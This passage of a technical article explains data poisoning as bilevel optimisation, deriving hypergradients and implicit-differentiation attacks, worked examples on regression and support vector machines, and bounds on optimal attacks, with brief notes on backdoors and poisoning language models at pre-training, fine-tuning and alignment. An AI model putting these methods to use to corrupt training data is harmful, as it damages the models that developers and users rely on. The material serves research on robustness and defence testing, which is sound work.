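# Data poisoning as bilevel optimisation: its cost, and the methods borrowed from hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning

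## Data poisoning as a problem with two levels

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. An optimal poisoning attack is the choice of data that best serves the attacker, within some limit on how much data the attacker may change or add. Finding it is a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning that its objective depends on the solution of a second optimisation problem. Here the second problem is the victim's training, because the attacker's choice of data can be judged only by the model trained on it.

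Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, trace this two-level structure to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a leader who acts first and a follower who then makes the best response. In data poisoning the attacker leads and the victim follows, usually without knowing that there is a leader. According to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), the pioneering attack of this kind dates from 2012, when Battista Biggio and colleagues computed poison for support vector machines, a simple type of classifier. Poison for neural networks was much harder to compute. Many of the methods for doing so come from hyperparameter tuning, which chooses settings, such as the learning rate, that stay fixed during training, and from meta-learning, which optimises some part of training, such as the starting weights, so that later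 training goes well.

### From training data to a model

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. A simple spam filter has one parameter per word. It adds up the parameters of all the words in an email and files the email as spam if the total passes a threshold. To set the parameters, the developer collects training data, in this case old emails labelled "spam" or "not spam", and a training algorithm searches for parameters that make the filter reproduce those labels.

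The search scores each setting of the parameters by its loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are far from the labels and low when they are close. The usual search method is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The algorithm moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, computes the gradient again, and repeats until the loss stops falling or the developer ends the training. Training a large network takes many thousands of these steps, each using a small random batch of examples.

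A low loss on the training data is weak evidence of a good model, because a model with enough parameters can memorise its examples. Developers therefore keep some labelled data out of training. They use validation data to compare versions of a model during development, and test data to measure the final version. An attacker needs held-out data too, because some poison does harm that shows only on examples outside the training set.

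*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2024) describes an attack on a spam filter. A company wants to block a competitor's promotional emails, so it floods the recipient with spam that contains the competitor's name. When the recipient's filter retrains on this spam, it learns to treat the name as a sign of spam and sends the competitor's real emails to the junk folder. The attacker influences the filter only through training, which makes optimal attacks hard to compute.

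Attackers can often get corrupted data into a training set by ordinary means. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of outsider. Some put corrupted material on the web and wait for a scraper to collect it, while others, such as the users of a chatbot or a spam filter, can send samples directly to whoever assembles the data. For language models, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts pre-training, fine-tuning and preference alignment as separate points of exposure.

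### Goals, budgets and knowledge

An indiscriminate attack is meant to lower accuracy on all inputs. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) added 3% poisoned data to the Enron emails and raised a linear spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24%. The same share of poisoned data raised the error on IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29%. A victim who checked the model's accuracy before using it would easily notice damage on this scale and would probably discard the model.

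A targeted attack aims to change the output on one or a few chosen inputs and leave all other outputs unchanged. An illustration in *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) shows a poisoned network that classifies one photograph of a parrot as a dog but still classifies an eagle, an owl and a lovebird correctly. Validation accuracy looks normal, so the attack is likely to go unnoticed until the network is given that photograph.

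Backdoor attacks make a model give the attacker's label to any input that carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Besides poisoning the training data, someone has to add the trigger to the input when the model is in use. But the attacker need not know in advance which inputs will matter, as Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) point out in *Witches' Brew*. Many backdoor attacks use a fixed pattern and do not optimise the training data, so they play a smaller part in what follows.

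Whatever the goal, the attack needs a poisoning budget, which limits the share or number of training examples the attacker may change and how far each may change. Koh and colleagues allow at most 3% of added points, but those points may lie anywhere that an outlier filter tolerates. Geiping and colleagues alter 0.1% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and move no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale that runs to 255. Theirs is a clean-label attack, which alters inputs slightly and leaves their labels correct, so that a person looking through the data sees nothing wrong. Some indiscriminate clean-label attacks on deep networks instead change most or all of the training set by tiny amounts. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* describes this as a very demanding setting, since few attackers control that much of anybody's data. When papers use different budgets, their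 success rates are weak evidence of which method is better.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything, including the clean data, the type of model and the training algorithm. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, call this perfect knowledge. They contrast it with limited knowledge, where the attacker lacks the victim's data or learning algorithm and instead trains a surrogate model, hoping that poison computed on it will also work on the victim's model. Geiping and colleagues assume a level of knowledge between these two. Their attacker knows the victim's network architecture but neither knows nor controls the random starting weights or the order in which training goes through the data.

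### The formulation

Write p for everything the attacker sets, as one long list of numbers. The attack is then the problem

maximise F(p, θ∗(p)) over all p in P,

where θ∗(p) is the θ that minimises L(p, θ).

The second line is the inner problem, the victim's training. L(p, θ) is the training loss of a model with parameters θ on the full training set, including the poison p. The notation omits the clean examples because they stay fixed. Training with poison p ends at the parameters θ∗(p). The first line is the outer problem, the attacker's choice of poison. P is the set of poisons the budget allows, and F scores the trained model from the attacker's point of view. Evaluating F(p, θ∗(p)) means fixing p, training the model to the end, and then scoring the result.

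Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, give one of the tidiest instances. Logistic regression is a classifier that works much like the spam filter above, but turns the total into a probability. The attacker adds a fixed number of examples with labels chosen in advance, and p consists of their features, each between 0 and 1. L is the logistic loss on the clean and added examples together, plus a penalty λ‖θ‖² that keeps the parameters small. F is the logistic loss on the clean examples alone. Only L includes the penalty, because it is part of how the victim trains the classifier and the attacker has no interest in small parameters.

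The penalty also ensures that the training loss has exactly one minimiser when λ is above zero, so θ∗(p) is a proper function of p. Neural networks usually have many minimisers, and for them the formulation is incomplete without a rule for choosing one. An "optimistic" convention in bilevel optimisation assumes that the follower picks whichever minimiser suits the leader best. This is unrealistic for an attacker, because nothing in the victim's training favours the minimiser that best suits the attack. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead evaluate F at the solution that the training algorithm actually finds.

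In an indiscriminate attack, F is the loss on clean validation data. The attacker tries to raise this loss, while training lowers the loss on data of the same kind. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* gives this conflict as one reason the problem is hard.

A targeted attack looks different. The attacker has a target input and a label that the model should give it, and wants the loss on that pair to be low. Maximising the negative of a loss is the same as minimising the loss, so the problem becomes

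minimise ℓ(target, attacker's label; θ∗(p)) over all p in P,

where θ∗(p) is the θ that minimises L(p, θ),

and now both levels minimise. Huang and colleagues write it in this form. The change of sign matters more than it may seem to. A network with millions of parameters can fit its whole training set and still give one wrong answer somewhere else, so a θ that satisfies victim and attacker at once very likely exists, and the attacker's job is to steer training towards it. Muñoz-González and colleagues get the same effect with a relabelled validation set. The attacker writes the desired wrong labels on some examples, leaves the true labels on the rest, and minimises the loss on all of them, which also keeps the model accurate where it should stay accurate.

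Most published variants change what p is, or what training does with it:

- In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) the poison replaces clean examples, so the training set keeps its size. The attack starts from copies of randomly drawn training points and retrains the model after each update of the poison.
- In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) the attacker invents no data points. The points are real, and the attacker shifts the values that a regression model should predict for them, within a total budget for all the shifts together.
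- Koh and colleagues put a defence into the problem. The victim first discards points that look anomalous and trains on what remains, so useful poison has to survive the filter. The victim fits the filter to the poisoned data, which means that the poison also influences what counts as anomalous.
- In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) the victim is a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns a policy by trial and reward. The inner problem is the search for the best policy in a corrupted model of the environment. The attacker minimises the reward which that policy earns in the real environment, and pays a penalty for making the corrupted model too different from the true one.

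Some attacks in the literature don't start from this two-level formulation, but Goldblum and colleagues treat them as heuristics for the same problem. This seems right, because each of them replaces the model that training would produce with something that takes less computation, and its success depends on how well the replacement predicts the result of training.

### The hypergradient

If p contained only two or three numbers, the attacker could try many values, train a model for each and keep the best. With more numbers the natural approach is to treat p as training treats θ and follow a gradient. The gradient of the outer objective with respect to the outer variables, taken through training, is the hypergradient; some papers call it a metagradient. The chain rule splits it into two parts:

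hypergradient = ∂F/∂p + (dθ∗/dp)ᵀ ∂F/∂θ.

The term ∂F/∂p is the direct effect of the poison on the score with the model held fixed. The product after it is the indirect effect: how the trained parameters move when the poison moves, times how the score moves when the parameters move. (The raised T only flips the matrix so that the sizes match.)

In a toy example, the model is a single number θ, and training chooses the θ with the smallest sum of squared distances to the data, which is the average of the data. The clean data are 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the attacker may add one number p between 0 and 10, so training gives θ∗(p) = (8 + p)/5. The attacker wants θ far from a validation value of 2, and so maximises F = (θ − 2)². F does not contain p, so the direct effect of p on F is zero, and the hypergradient is the effect of p on θ∗, which is 1/5, times the effect of θ on F, which is 2(θ − 2). At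 p = 4, training gives θ∗ = 2.4, and the hypergradient is 1/5 × 0.8 = 0.16. This is positive, so the attacker raises p, and only the limit of 10 stops the increase, at which point F is 2.56.

An attacker who starts at p = 1 does worse. The hypergradient there is −0.08, so the attacker lowers p to 0 and stops with F = 0.16, a sixteenth of the highest possible value. Gradient methods find a local optimum, which can be a poor one even in a problem this small.

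In real attacks the direct effect is usually zero too, because the attacker scores the model on data that does not contain the poison. The factor ∂F/∂θ is easy to compute because it is the gradient of a loss with respect to the model's parameters, which every training program already computes. Muñoz-González and colleagues call the remaining factor, dθ∗/dp, the main difficulty, and *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* singles out the same derivative nine years later. In the toy case a formula gave its value as 1/5, but a neural network has no formula for θ∗(p), which can only be found through a long computation. The derivative is also a matrix, with a row for every parameter and a column for every number in p. Huang and colleagues computed sets of 500 poison images for CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours. Each set contains about 1.5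 million numbers, so for a network with a million parameters the matrix would have about 1.5 trillion entries. Filling it by brute force, by changing one number slightly and training again, would take 1.5 million training runs for a single step of the attack.

Attackers do not compute the matrix itself. They need only its product with ∂F/∂θ, which they can get without forming the matrix. For models with a well-behaved loss, they can derive the product from the condition that the gradient of L vanishes at θ∗(p). To run the attack, they train on the current poison, compute the hypergradient, move p a small step along it, and push p back into the allowed set P if it has left. They repeat these steps until the score stops improving.

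### Tuning and meta-learning as the same problem

The loop, which did not originate with poisoning, also appears in hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018) showed in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* that these two fields, whose literatures overlap little, were solving the same bilevel problem under different names. Their simplest tuning example is ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty λ‖θ‖² on its parameters. The inner problem fits the model for a given λ, and the outer problem picks the λ whose fitted model has the lowest error on validation data.

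In meta-learning, the data consist of many small tasks, such as telling apart five handwritten characters after seeing one example of each. All tasks share the lower layers of a network, and each has its own small classifier on top. The inner problem trains these classifiers. The outer problem adjusts the shared layers so that the trained classifiers do well on held-out examples. Liao and colleagues list data poisoning alongside hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning as a case of the same framework, and it closely resembles both.

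| | Outer variable | Inner problem | Outer objective | Typical number of outer variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The poison p: features, pixels or labels of some training examples | The victim trains on clean and poisoned data | Loss on validation data (to maximise), or loss on a target with the attacker's label (to minimise) | About a thousand for 20 emails with 54 features each; 1.5 million for 500 small images |
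| Hyperparameter tuning | Settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty | The developer trains a model with those settings | Error on validation data (to minimise) | A handful to a few hundred; far more with hypergradients |
| Meta-learning | Shared starting weights or shared layers | Short training on each of many small tasks | Validation error summed over the tasks (to minimise) | As many as there are shared weights: tens of thousands in a small network, millions in a large one |

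The difference between the rows is sometimes small. *Far-HO* (Franceschi, Grazzi and colleagues, 2018), a software package for such problems, treats the weight of each training example in the loss as a hyperparameter. Tuning these weights is already a way of choosing training data, as poisoning is, but for a benign purpose.

In their 2018 framework, Franceschi and colleagues replace full training with a fixed number of steps, T, and differentiate through those steps. They prove that the solutions of this approximate problem approach those of the exact one as T grows, provided that the inner problem has a unique minimiser for every setting and some continuity conditions hold. Logistic regression with a penalty meets these conditions, but deep networks generally do not. Training a deep network may therefore settle in a minimiser that gives a poor value of the outer objective, however large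 T is.

The other result comes from an experiment that measured how much the indirect effect contributes to accuracy. On a standard test with five classes of photographs and one example of each, the full method classified 47.5% of new images correctly. When the researchers set the derivative of the trained parameters to zero and kept only the direct effect, accuracy fell to 41.1%. Meta-learning can still work with this shortcut because the shared layers are part of the final model and affect its score directly. In poisoning the direct effect is zero, so the same shortcut would leave the attacker with no gradient.

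One difference between poisoning and hyperparameter tuning is the size of the problem, which limits the methods an attacker can borrow. Franceschi and colleagues estimate that random search can handle a few dozen hyperparameters, and that Bayesian methods, which build a statistical model of the outer objective, can handle a few hundred. Neither can handle 1.5 million pixels unless the attacker first finds a way to describe the poison with far fewer numbers. Hypergradients scale better. In the procedure of Franceschi and colleagues, the running time grows with T and the number of parameters but does not depend on the number of outer variables.

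Poisoned data also has to remain valid. A penalty strength only has to be positive, but a poisoned image has to stay within its pixel limits and a poisoned email has to contain whole numbers of words. For images, the attacker can update p without regard to the limits and then clip it to the nearest allowed value. Word counts are harder to handle because they can only change by whole numbers, and a gradient only describes the effect of small changes.

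The most awkward difference from hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning is that the attacker does not run the inner problem. An engineer who tunes a learning rate uses it in their own training, so an error in the hypergradient shows up in the next run. Huang and colleagues stress that in tuning and meta-learning the same agent oversees both levels, while the victim of poisoning draws random starting weights and a random order of examples that the attacker never sees. They found that poison computed on a single surrogate network overfitted to that network. A perfect solution for one model is therefore less useful than a rough one that works on many, which changes what counts as a good method for the bilevel problem.

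### Why researchers compute optimal attacks

Most of this work aims to find out how robust learning is in the worst case. Koh and colleagues tested five defences that remove suspicious points before training. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters, but their own attacks, optimised to evade the filters, raised error from 3% to 24%. They write that defences tested only against basic attacks "might give a false sense of security". For the same reason, they let their attacker see the clean training data and even the test set. Real attackers may know less, but a defence should not depend on their ignorance.

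Muñoz-González and colleagues describe attacks with perfect knowledge as showing upper bounds on the damage, but this holds only if the attacker has truly solved the problem. A gradient method can stop at a local optimum, like the attacker stuck at p = 0 above, so the damage it finds is a lower bound on the worst case. Costa and colleagues rewrite the problem so that a global solver can also compute an upper bound on the damage from any attack within the budget. On eight datasets, their version gave much tighter upper bounds within the same time limit. Even with logistic regression, which is about as easy as the inner problem gets, it remained difficult to prove that a given attack was the best possible.

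Neural networks have no such bound, so the failure of one attack can mislead. In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues had little success against deep networks and concluded that these resist poisoning better than other learners. Three years later Huang and colleagues used a different approximation to the same bilevel problem and made targeted clean-label attacks work on deep networks trained from scratch. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the earlier attack mainly aimed to reduce overall accuracy, while the later one targeted single images. In 2022 *Wild Patterns Reloaded* still treated it as an open question whether an attacker with a small share of the data can ruin a deep network's overall accuracy.

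## Exact and near-exact attacks on simple models

For some simple models, the derivative dθ∗/dp that makes attacks on neural networks take so much computation has an exact formula. These models include ridge regression and logistic regression with a penalty, because the penalty makes their training loss strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. Such a loss has exactly one minimiser, which is also the only point where its gradient is zero. The attacker can therefore replace the inner problem of finding the θ that minimises L(p, θ) with the equation ∇θL(p, θ) = 0.

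The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, describes the loss's curvature. Costa and colleagues prove that this loss is strongly convex for logistic regression. The logistic loss never curves downwards, and the penalty λ‖θ‖² adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction, so the total curvature is at least 2λ whatever data the attacker adds.

Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so its solution can jump as an attacker moves a poisoned point. Suppose a dataset contains the same feature twice, and the clean points are (1, 1) with response 1 and (2, 2) with response 2. Any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit these points exactly. If the attacker adds the point (0.01, 0) with response 1, the coefficients become 100 and −99, and moving the point to (0.001, 0) changes them to 1,000 and −999. At (0, 0) the added point has no influence, and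 any pair that adds up to 1 is again a solution. The loss is convex throughout, but its minimiser is discontinuous at (0, 0) and so has no gradient there.

The general case is worse. *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2024) proves that even when F and L are both perfectly smooth, the attacker's score can be almost any function of p, including one with jumps. For problems built from polynomials, requiring the inner problem to be convex, but not strongly convex, does little to narrow the range of possible functions. One remedy, used in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, is to supply the missing curvature by adding a squared-norm term to a convex inner problem, along with a smoothing term. The paper proves that, under local conditions, the resulting solutions approach stationary points of the original problem,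 where a small change in p brings no first-order gain.

### The implicit formula

At the trained parameters the gradient of the training loss is zero, and this holds for every choice of poison:

∇L(p, θ∗(p)) = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. If the attacker changes p slightly, this gradient changes for two reasons: the poison enters the loss directly, and the trained parameters move. The gradient has to stay at zero, so the two changes must cancel:

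M + H · dθ∗/dp = 0.

Here H is the Hessian. M is the mixed second derivative, which gives the rate at which ∇L changes when p changes and θ stays where it is. Solving for the unknown derivative gives

dθ∗/dp = −H⁻¹ M.

Strong convexity guarantees that the inverse of H exists. The formula resembles a force divided by a stiffness. M measures how strongly a change in the poison pushes the parameters, and H measures how strongly the loss resists that push. This way of obtaining the derivative is called implicit differentiation. It uses only the optimality condition at the final parameters, so the training steps do not appear in the formula.

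Substituting the formula into the hypergradient gives

hypergradient = ∂F/∂p − Mᵀ H⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ,

which Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, derive in the same way. The order of multiplication decides the cost. An attacker who works from the right first solves the linear system H v = ∂F/∂θ for a single vector v, and then multiplies v by −Mᵀ. That is one linear system per hypergradient, however many numbers the poison contains. For a spam filter with 57 features a computer solves it almost instantly, while for a large network the attacker has to approximate the solution.

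A ridge regression with one coefficient w and no intercept is small enough to check by hand. The clean points are (1, 1) and (2, 2), the penalty strength is 1, and the attacker adds one point (u, −1), with u anywhere between 0 and 3. The training loss is

L(u, w) = (w − 1)² + (2w − 2)² + (uw + 1)² + w².

Its derivative with respect to w is 2[(6 + u²)w − 5 + u], which is zero at

w(u) = (5 − u)/(6 + u²).

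At u = 1 the trained coefficient is 4/7. Differentiating the formula for w(u) directly gives

dw/du = (u² − 10u − 6)/(6 + u²)² = −15/49 ≈ −0.306.

The implicit route starts from the second derivatives of L. At u = 1 and w = 4/7, the Hessian is 2(6 + u²) = 14 and the mixed derivative is 2(2uw + 1) = 30/7, so

dw/du = −(30/7)/14 = −15/49.

The two answers agree, but the implicit calculation required only the value of w after training, not the formula for w(u). The attacker can get that value for any model that a computer can train to its optimum.

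The attacker wants a high squared loss on the clean points, F = (w − 1)² + (2w − 2)² = 5(w − 1)². At u = 1, the derivative of F with respect to w is −30/7, and multiplying it by dw/du = −15/49 gives a hypergradient of about 1.31. This is positive, so the attacker raises u. Because w keeps falling as u rises over the whole allowed range, the best attack is u = 3. It lowers w from its unpoisoned value of 5/6 to 2/15 and raises the clean loss from 0.14 to 3.76.

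### From support vector machines to regression

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, applied the same idea to support vector machines, for which the formula does not quite work. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Its loss is zero for points beyond the margin and rises linearly for the rest, so it has no second derivative at the kink where the two parts meet. They worked instead from the machine's optimality conditions, which sort the training points into groups. Points beyond the margin have no influence on the boundary, points that violate the margin have a fixed maximum influence, and points exactly on it have something in between. As long as no point changes group, a small move of the poison shifts the boundary smoothly, and differentiating the conditions gives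 a linear system much like the one above.

Their basic attack adds one point. The point starts as a copy of an example from one class with the label of the other, and then follows the gradient of the validation loss, with the model retrained after every step. The steps have to be small, because a large one could move points between groups and make the derivative wrong. If the added point drifts beyond the margin, it loses all influence and the search stalls.

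Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the effect of the mislabelled image it started from. The optimised 7 had a straighter lower stroke and looked more like a 1. With only 100 images, each one has a large influence on the model, and the results varied widely between runs. In a separate test, they mapped the attacker's whole objective by training a new support vector machine for every possible position of the poisoned point. They used two-dimensional data because such a map is infeasible for images with 784 pixels. The objective was not convex, but gradient ascent still reached a good local maximum.

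Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, generalised the derivation from support vector machines to models with a convex training problem. Their method differentiates the optimality conditions of the training problem and takes gradient steps on the data. The data must be able to change gradually, which rules out changing class labels, and the matrix in the linear system must be invertible. They point out that for logistic regression this matrix is the Hessian, which is invertible because it is positive definite.

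They also posed a different problem from Biggio and colleagues. Their attacker chooses target parameters and tries to make training end near them while changing the data as little as possible. (Later attacks on larger models also begin by choosing a bad model.) The outer objective is the distance from the target parameters plus a measure of how much the data changed. In one experiment, the attacker wanted a logistic regression spam filter to ignore the word "credit". The obvious method is to set the count of that word to zero in every email. The optimised attack reached the same parameters with a total change of 232, measured by their effort function, compared with 390 for the obvious method. For a support vector machine that predicted wine quality, the figures were 370 and 515.

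One of Mei and Zhu's examples has an exact solution. The data are the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000, and ordinary least squares fits a slope of −0.1 days per year, a warming trend. The attacker can change only the recorded numbers of days, and wants a slope of zero or more. The fitted slope is a linear function of those numbers, so the bilevel problem reduces to a convex one that Mei and Zhu solve with a formula. The solution depends on how the attacker measures the size of the changes. Minimising the sum of squared changes spreads small changes over the whole century, while minimising the sum of absolute changes puts the entire change into a single year at one end of the record. With a slope of −0.1, the second attack adds roughly 170 days of ice to that year. This is optimal for its objective, but anyone looking at the data would notice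 it, because the objective does not account for detection.

In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) again sought to cause maximum damage, this time to linear regression. They computed the derivative from the optimality condition, as above, and improved one poison point at a time. Because the response in regression is a number, they could optimise it together with the features, whereas attackers in classification had to fix each label in advance. They tested the attack on data about house prices, loans and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, poisoning up to 20% of the training data. It produced a mean squared error up to 6.83 times that of an attack they had adapted from classification, and up to 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model. On the warfarin data, with 20% poison, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients under LASSO,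 a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

The factor of 6.83 comes from LASSO on the house prices, and the gradient method accounts for only part of it. The adapted attack reached an error of 0.054, and optimising the responses as well as the features did not improve on this (0.052). The error rose to 0.369 only when the attacker also scored the poison on separate validation data instead of the clean training data. So the choice of outer objective mattered at least as much as what the attacker was allowed to optimise.

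Jagielski and colleagues also built a statistical attack that uses no bilevel optimisation. It relies on their observation that the most harmful points lie near the corners of the allowed range, as u = 3 does in the ridge example. The attack draws random points that resemble the training data, rounds their features to the nearest corner, and sets each response to whichever extreme does more harm. On the house-price data it took about a tenth of a second, while the optimised attack took 337 seconds on ridge regression and 408 on LASSO. It usually did less damage than the optimised attack, but it did 11% more for LASSO on the loan data. Either the gradient search had stopped at a poor local optimum, or the loss it maximised was an imperfect guide to the test error.

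They used the optimised attacks to test defences. Two standard methods for handling outliers sometimes made ridge regression perform worse than it did with no defence. Their own method, TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model to the points with the smallest errors, kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. This test is weaker than it may seem, because TRIM takes the number of poisoned points as an input and the attacks were optimised against an undefended model.

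### Looking for the best possible attack

All of these gradient attacks can still stop at a poor local optimum, like the attacker stuck at p = 0 in the earlier toy example, because a strongly convex inner problem makes the hypergradient exact but does not make the outer problem convex. The toy attacker had only one number to choose and could have tried both ends of its range. The house-price data have 275 features after conversion to numbers, so the range of allowed values for a single poison point has 2²⁷⁵ corners, which is too many to try.

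Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so a fast algorithm for them would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Mehra and Hamm cite a 1991 result that they remain NP-hard even when the outer objective is linear and the inner one quadratic. With both levels linear, *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) proves that deciding whether the leader can reach a given value is still NP-complete when the leader controls a single variable, so limiting an attacker to one variable would not make such problems easy. *Descent Approaches for Quadratic Bilevel Programming* (1992) proves that checking whether a given solution is even locally optimal is also NP-hard. When both objectives are polynomials and the inner one need not be convex, Bolte and colleagues place the problem one level above NP.

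These theorems concern the worst cases in broad families of problems. They do not show that poisoning a particular classifier is one of those cases, and NP-hardness does not imply that an exact algorithm must take exponential time. Experiments are needed to find out how close an attacker can get to the best attack on a real dataset.

Costa and colleagues ran such experiments on logistic regression in 2026, with eight datasets and poisoning budgets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the clean training set. They treated both the poison and the trained parameters as unknowns, with the optimality condition as a constraint, and ran a local solver on this single-level problem from five random starting points. The five runs together took less than a second on average for seven of the datasets. Spambase, the largest, took about 68 seconds at the 5% budget and 8 to 10 seconds at the other three.

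The largest drop in test accuracy was 0.29, on a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes with a 20% budget. On Spambase, accuracy fell by 0.26 with a 5% budget and hardly any further with larger ones, although the loss that the attacker maximises kept rising, from about 908 to 998. On Smarket, where the task is to predict the direction of the stock market, the drop was never more than about 0.01, because the clean model was right only 51% of the time and so was already almost at chance.

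Costa and colleagues used a global solver to find out how much better an attack could be. The solver computes an upper limit on the damage, called a dual bound, by relaxing the problem, which means replacing the difficult constraints with looser convex ones. Every real attack satisfies the looser constraints, and so do some impossible ones, so the maximum of the relaxed problem is at least as high as the true maximum. The solver then splits the ranges of the variables into smaller pieces, where the relaxation is tighter, and repeats the process. The optimality gap is the difference between the dual bound and the damage done by the best attack found, as a percentage of that damage. A gap of zero proves that the attack is the best possible.

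For a dataset of breast biopsies with ten poison points, the best attack found raised the clean loss to 45.55. The dual bound was 73.8, which is 62% higher, so no choice of features for those ten points can push the loss above 73.8. Whether any attack can reach a loss between these two values is unknown.

The quality of the bound depends on how the solver receives the problem. In the direct form, the optimality condition contains the S-shaped curve that turns scores into probabilities, as well as products of unknown features and unknown parameters. Costa and colleagues removed the S-shaped curve with a classical inequality. Write z for the classifier's score on a training point, with the sign chosen so that a positive z is a mistake. The loss on that point is φ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). Give each point an extra variable a between 0 and 1. Then

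φ(z) + φ∗(a) − az ≥ 0, where φ∗(a) = a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a),

and the left side is zero only when a equals the slope of φ at z, which is the value that the optimality condition requires. If these left sides add up to zero over all training points, every a must be correct. The optimality condition also implies that the products az add up to −2λ‖θ‖², so the requirement becomes

Σ [φ(z) + φ∗(a)] + 2λ‖θ‖² ≤ 0.

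This constraint is convex. A change of variables then makes the optimality condition linear. The only remaining non-convex constraints are one equation per poison point, each containing products of two bounded variables. The new problem has the same solutions as the old one, but a solver can relax it much more tightly.

The table gives the gaps that remained for two of the budgets after an hour of search with all the variable bounds that Costa and colleagues derived.

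| Dataset | Direct form, 5% budget | Convex form, 5% budget | Direct form, 15% budget | Convex form, 15% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 227.1% | 62.0% | 134.9% | 78.3% |
| Smarket | 4.2% | 4.2% | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| Glass (fgl) | 39.2% | 9.0% | 38.5% | 23.4% |
| College | 66.4% | 23.1% | 45.3% | 26.3% |
| Orange juice (OJ) | 55.3% | 19.9% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Banknote | 42.9% | 18.5% | 29.8% | 25.1% |
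| Ionosphere | 45.6% | 18.3% | 30.8% | 20.9% |
| Spambase | 10.0% | 6.0% | 12.5% | 9.8% |

None of the 128 runs, which covered four variants of the method on every dataset and budget, proved an attack optimal. The direct form did especially badly. In an hour, the solver never improved on a bound that can be derived without any search. Training cannot end at a higher loss than that of a classifier that gives every point a probability of one half, and this loss is known in advance. The table's figures for the direct form are the gaps to this bound. The gap on Smarket is small because the classifier there is barely better than a coin toss, so its loss is already close to the bound.

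The convex form reduced the gap by a factor of 1.6 in the median case and 4.35 at best. Its advantage shrinks as the budget grows, probably because each new poison point adds another non-convex equation. The attacks changed much less than the bounds. When the searches did find attacks, the attacks' losses were within about 6% of each other and often almost identical. This suggests that the quick local attacks may already be close to optimal and that most of the gap comes from loose bounds, but nobody has proved it.

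Even with a gap of zero, the bounds would cover only a narrow case. They apply to one split of each dataset, with a penalty strength of 1 and labels that the attacker does not choose. They limit the loss on the clean training data, and the Spambase results show that this loss and the test accuracy do not always change together.

Categorical features, such as the neighbourhood of a house, make the search harder still. A model usually stores each one as a set of columns in which exactly one entry is 1 and the others are 0, so a poison point with fractional entries is not valid data. Earlier attacks on regression either treated these entries as ordinary numbers and rounded them, or left them unchanged. *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) uses variables that can only be 0 or 1, which turns the attack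 into a mixed-integer problem. The inner problem is still ridge regression, but its optimality condition now multiplies the coefficients by the poison values twice. The commercial solver Gurobi reached a proven optimum only for toy cases with one poison point and at most two features of each type. It made slow progress with three poison points, and on datasets of the usual size it did not get past its first relaxation.

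The toy cases showed that choosing the categories well does more damage than optimising the numerical features alone, so Guedes-Ayala and colleagues wrote a heuristic for the full datasets. It first optimises the numerical features in batches with a local solver. It then switches each poison point to the categories with the largest or smallest coefficients, whichever push the prediction further from the recorded response, and refits the regression. The batch procedure alone raised the error over the previous best method by 2% to 8% on the house-price data, but by less than 1% on the warfarin data, which have only three numerical features.

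## Why the cost grows with neural networks

For ridge and logistic regression, training takes a fraction of a second, the Hessian of a small model fits into a few kilobytes, and each choice of poison leads to exactly one trained model. Neural networks have none of these advantages. The calculations below use round figures and assume four bytes per number, as is common in training.

### Repeated training

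Whenever the attacker changes the poison, the model trained on the old version is out of date. The safest response is to reset the parameters to their starting values and train again, which Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) call a cold start in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*. This is practical for the attack in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* because regression models train quickly.

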